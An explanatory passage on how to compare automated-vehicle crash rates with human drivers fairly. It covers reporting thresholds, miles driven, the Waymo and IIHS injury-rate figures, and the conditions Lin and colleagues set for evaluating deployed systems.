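Reported crashes are closer to the target, but most of them are minor. Until the federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even the slightest contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. Comparing all 736 with police records of crashes involving human drivers would have made the automated cars look far worse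 than they were.

Even a sound comparison of crash rates predicts relative death rates only if the ratio of deaths to crashes is the same for software and human drivers. It may not be, because software has a different mix of crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, cars run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

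### Counts without miles

A count of crashes also depends on how much a company drives. Waymo's driverless cars had 47 crashes in 2024 that a person would probably have reported, up from 16 in 2023, but they drove so much further in 2024 that the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 such crashes over the whole period, compared with Waymo's 64. We can't tell from these counts which company's cars were safer, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh and colleagues work, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

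It is also easy to make the mistake of comparing chatbots by their number of failures instead of their failure rate. An assistant with 20 known data disclosures in a million conversations is safer than one with 5 in 100,000, if both companies detect disclosures equally well and their customers make similar requests.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Lin and colleagues set out what an evaluator has to specify before using such records to compare deployed systems:

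- *Capability.* The evaluator defines what the comparison is about and shows that the recorded event represents it. A low number of takeovers isn't automatically evidence of safe driving.
- *Exposure.* The evaluator counts the opportunities for failure, such as miles or conversations.
- *Domain.* The evaluator states the places and conditions that the claim covers. Results from dry city streets don't support a claim about snow.
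- *Capture.* The evaluator documents how events enter the records and who classifies them. Otherwise a company with better sensors may appear to have more crashes.
- *Governance.* The evaluator discloses who controls the data and who chose the comparison group, and gives outsiders a way to check the result.

The last condition is difficult to meet because the company that runs a system usually has the best data and the strongest interest in a good result. Lin and colleagues would still let companies evaluate their own systems, since excluding them would often make a serious evaluation impossible, but they ask for openness and, where feasible, independent replication. They also want companies to plan what to record before deployment, because nobody can reconstruct missing exposure data afterwards. Their proposal is conceptual, and they haven't tested whether evaluators who follow it reach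 better conclusions.

### The newest crash rates

The newest large comparison by miles driven comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Teoh and colleagues' study covers only about 50 million miles, but its authors don't work for the company. These are the rates of crashes with injuries:

| | Waymo's comparison, through June 2026 | IIHS comparison, 2021 to 2024 |
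|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The rates differ because the two comparisons count injuries differently. Waymo includes any alleged injury and raises the human rate to allow for crashes that people don't report, while Teoh and colleagues leave out driverless crashes too minor for most people to report. Each method applies roughly the same standard to driverless cars and human drivers, and both give nearly the same reduction. This is good evidence that the reduction doesn't depend on one way of counting, but the comparisons aren't fully independent because both use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage figures.

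The estimated reduction in crashes also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, adjusted to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and finds a 90% reduction. Teoh and colleagues use a rate of 1.27, from a wider urban area, and find a reduction of about 76% in San Francisco.

Teoh and colleagues compared rates for all crashes that a person would report and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had driven too few miles there for a reliable comparison.

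Some of the reduction in injuries occurred because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that empty cars can still injure people outside them, and that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%. The airbag figure is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the cars had passengers.

These results apply to the streets and cities where Waymo drove. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow. Neither comparison fully adjusts for the time of day. The human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, so a lower crash rate than theirs doesn't show that the cars are as safe as a careful driver.

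There is still no comparison of deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo considers even its 271.3 million miles too few to compare deaths separately, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had about 3 crashes in that combined category, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. This is encouraging, but serious injuries are still a surrogate for deaths.

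The total also pools many versions of the software. Waymo says splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a precise comparison, and it uses separate safety checks to decide whether to release an update. A new version starts with no miles of its own, so anyone who applies the 82% to it has to assume the update hasn't introduced a rare failure.
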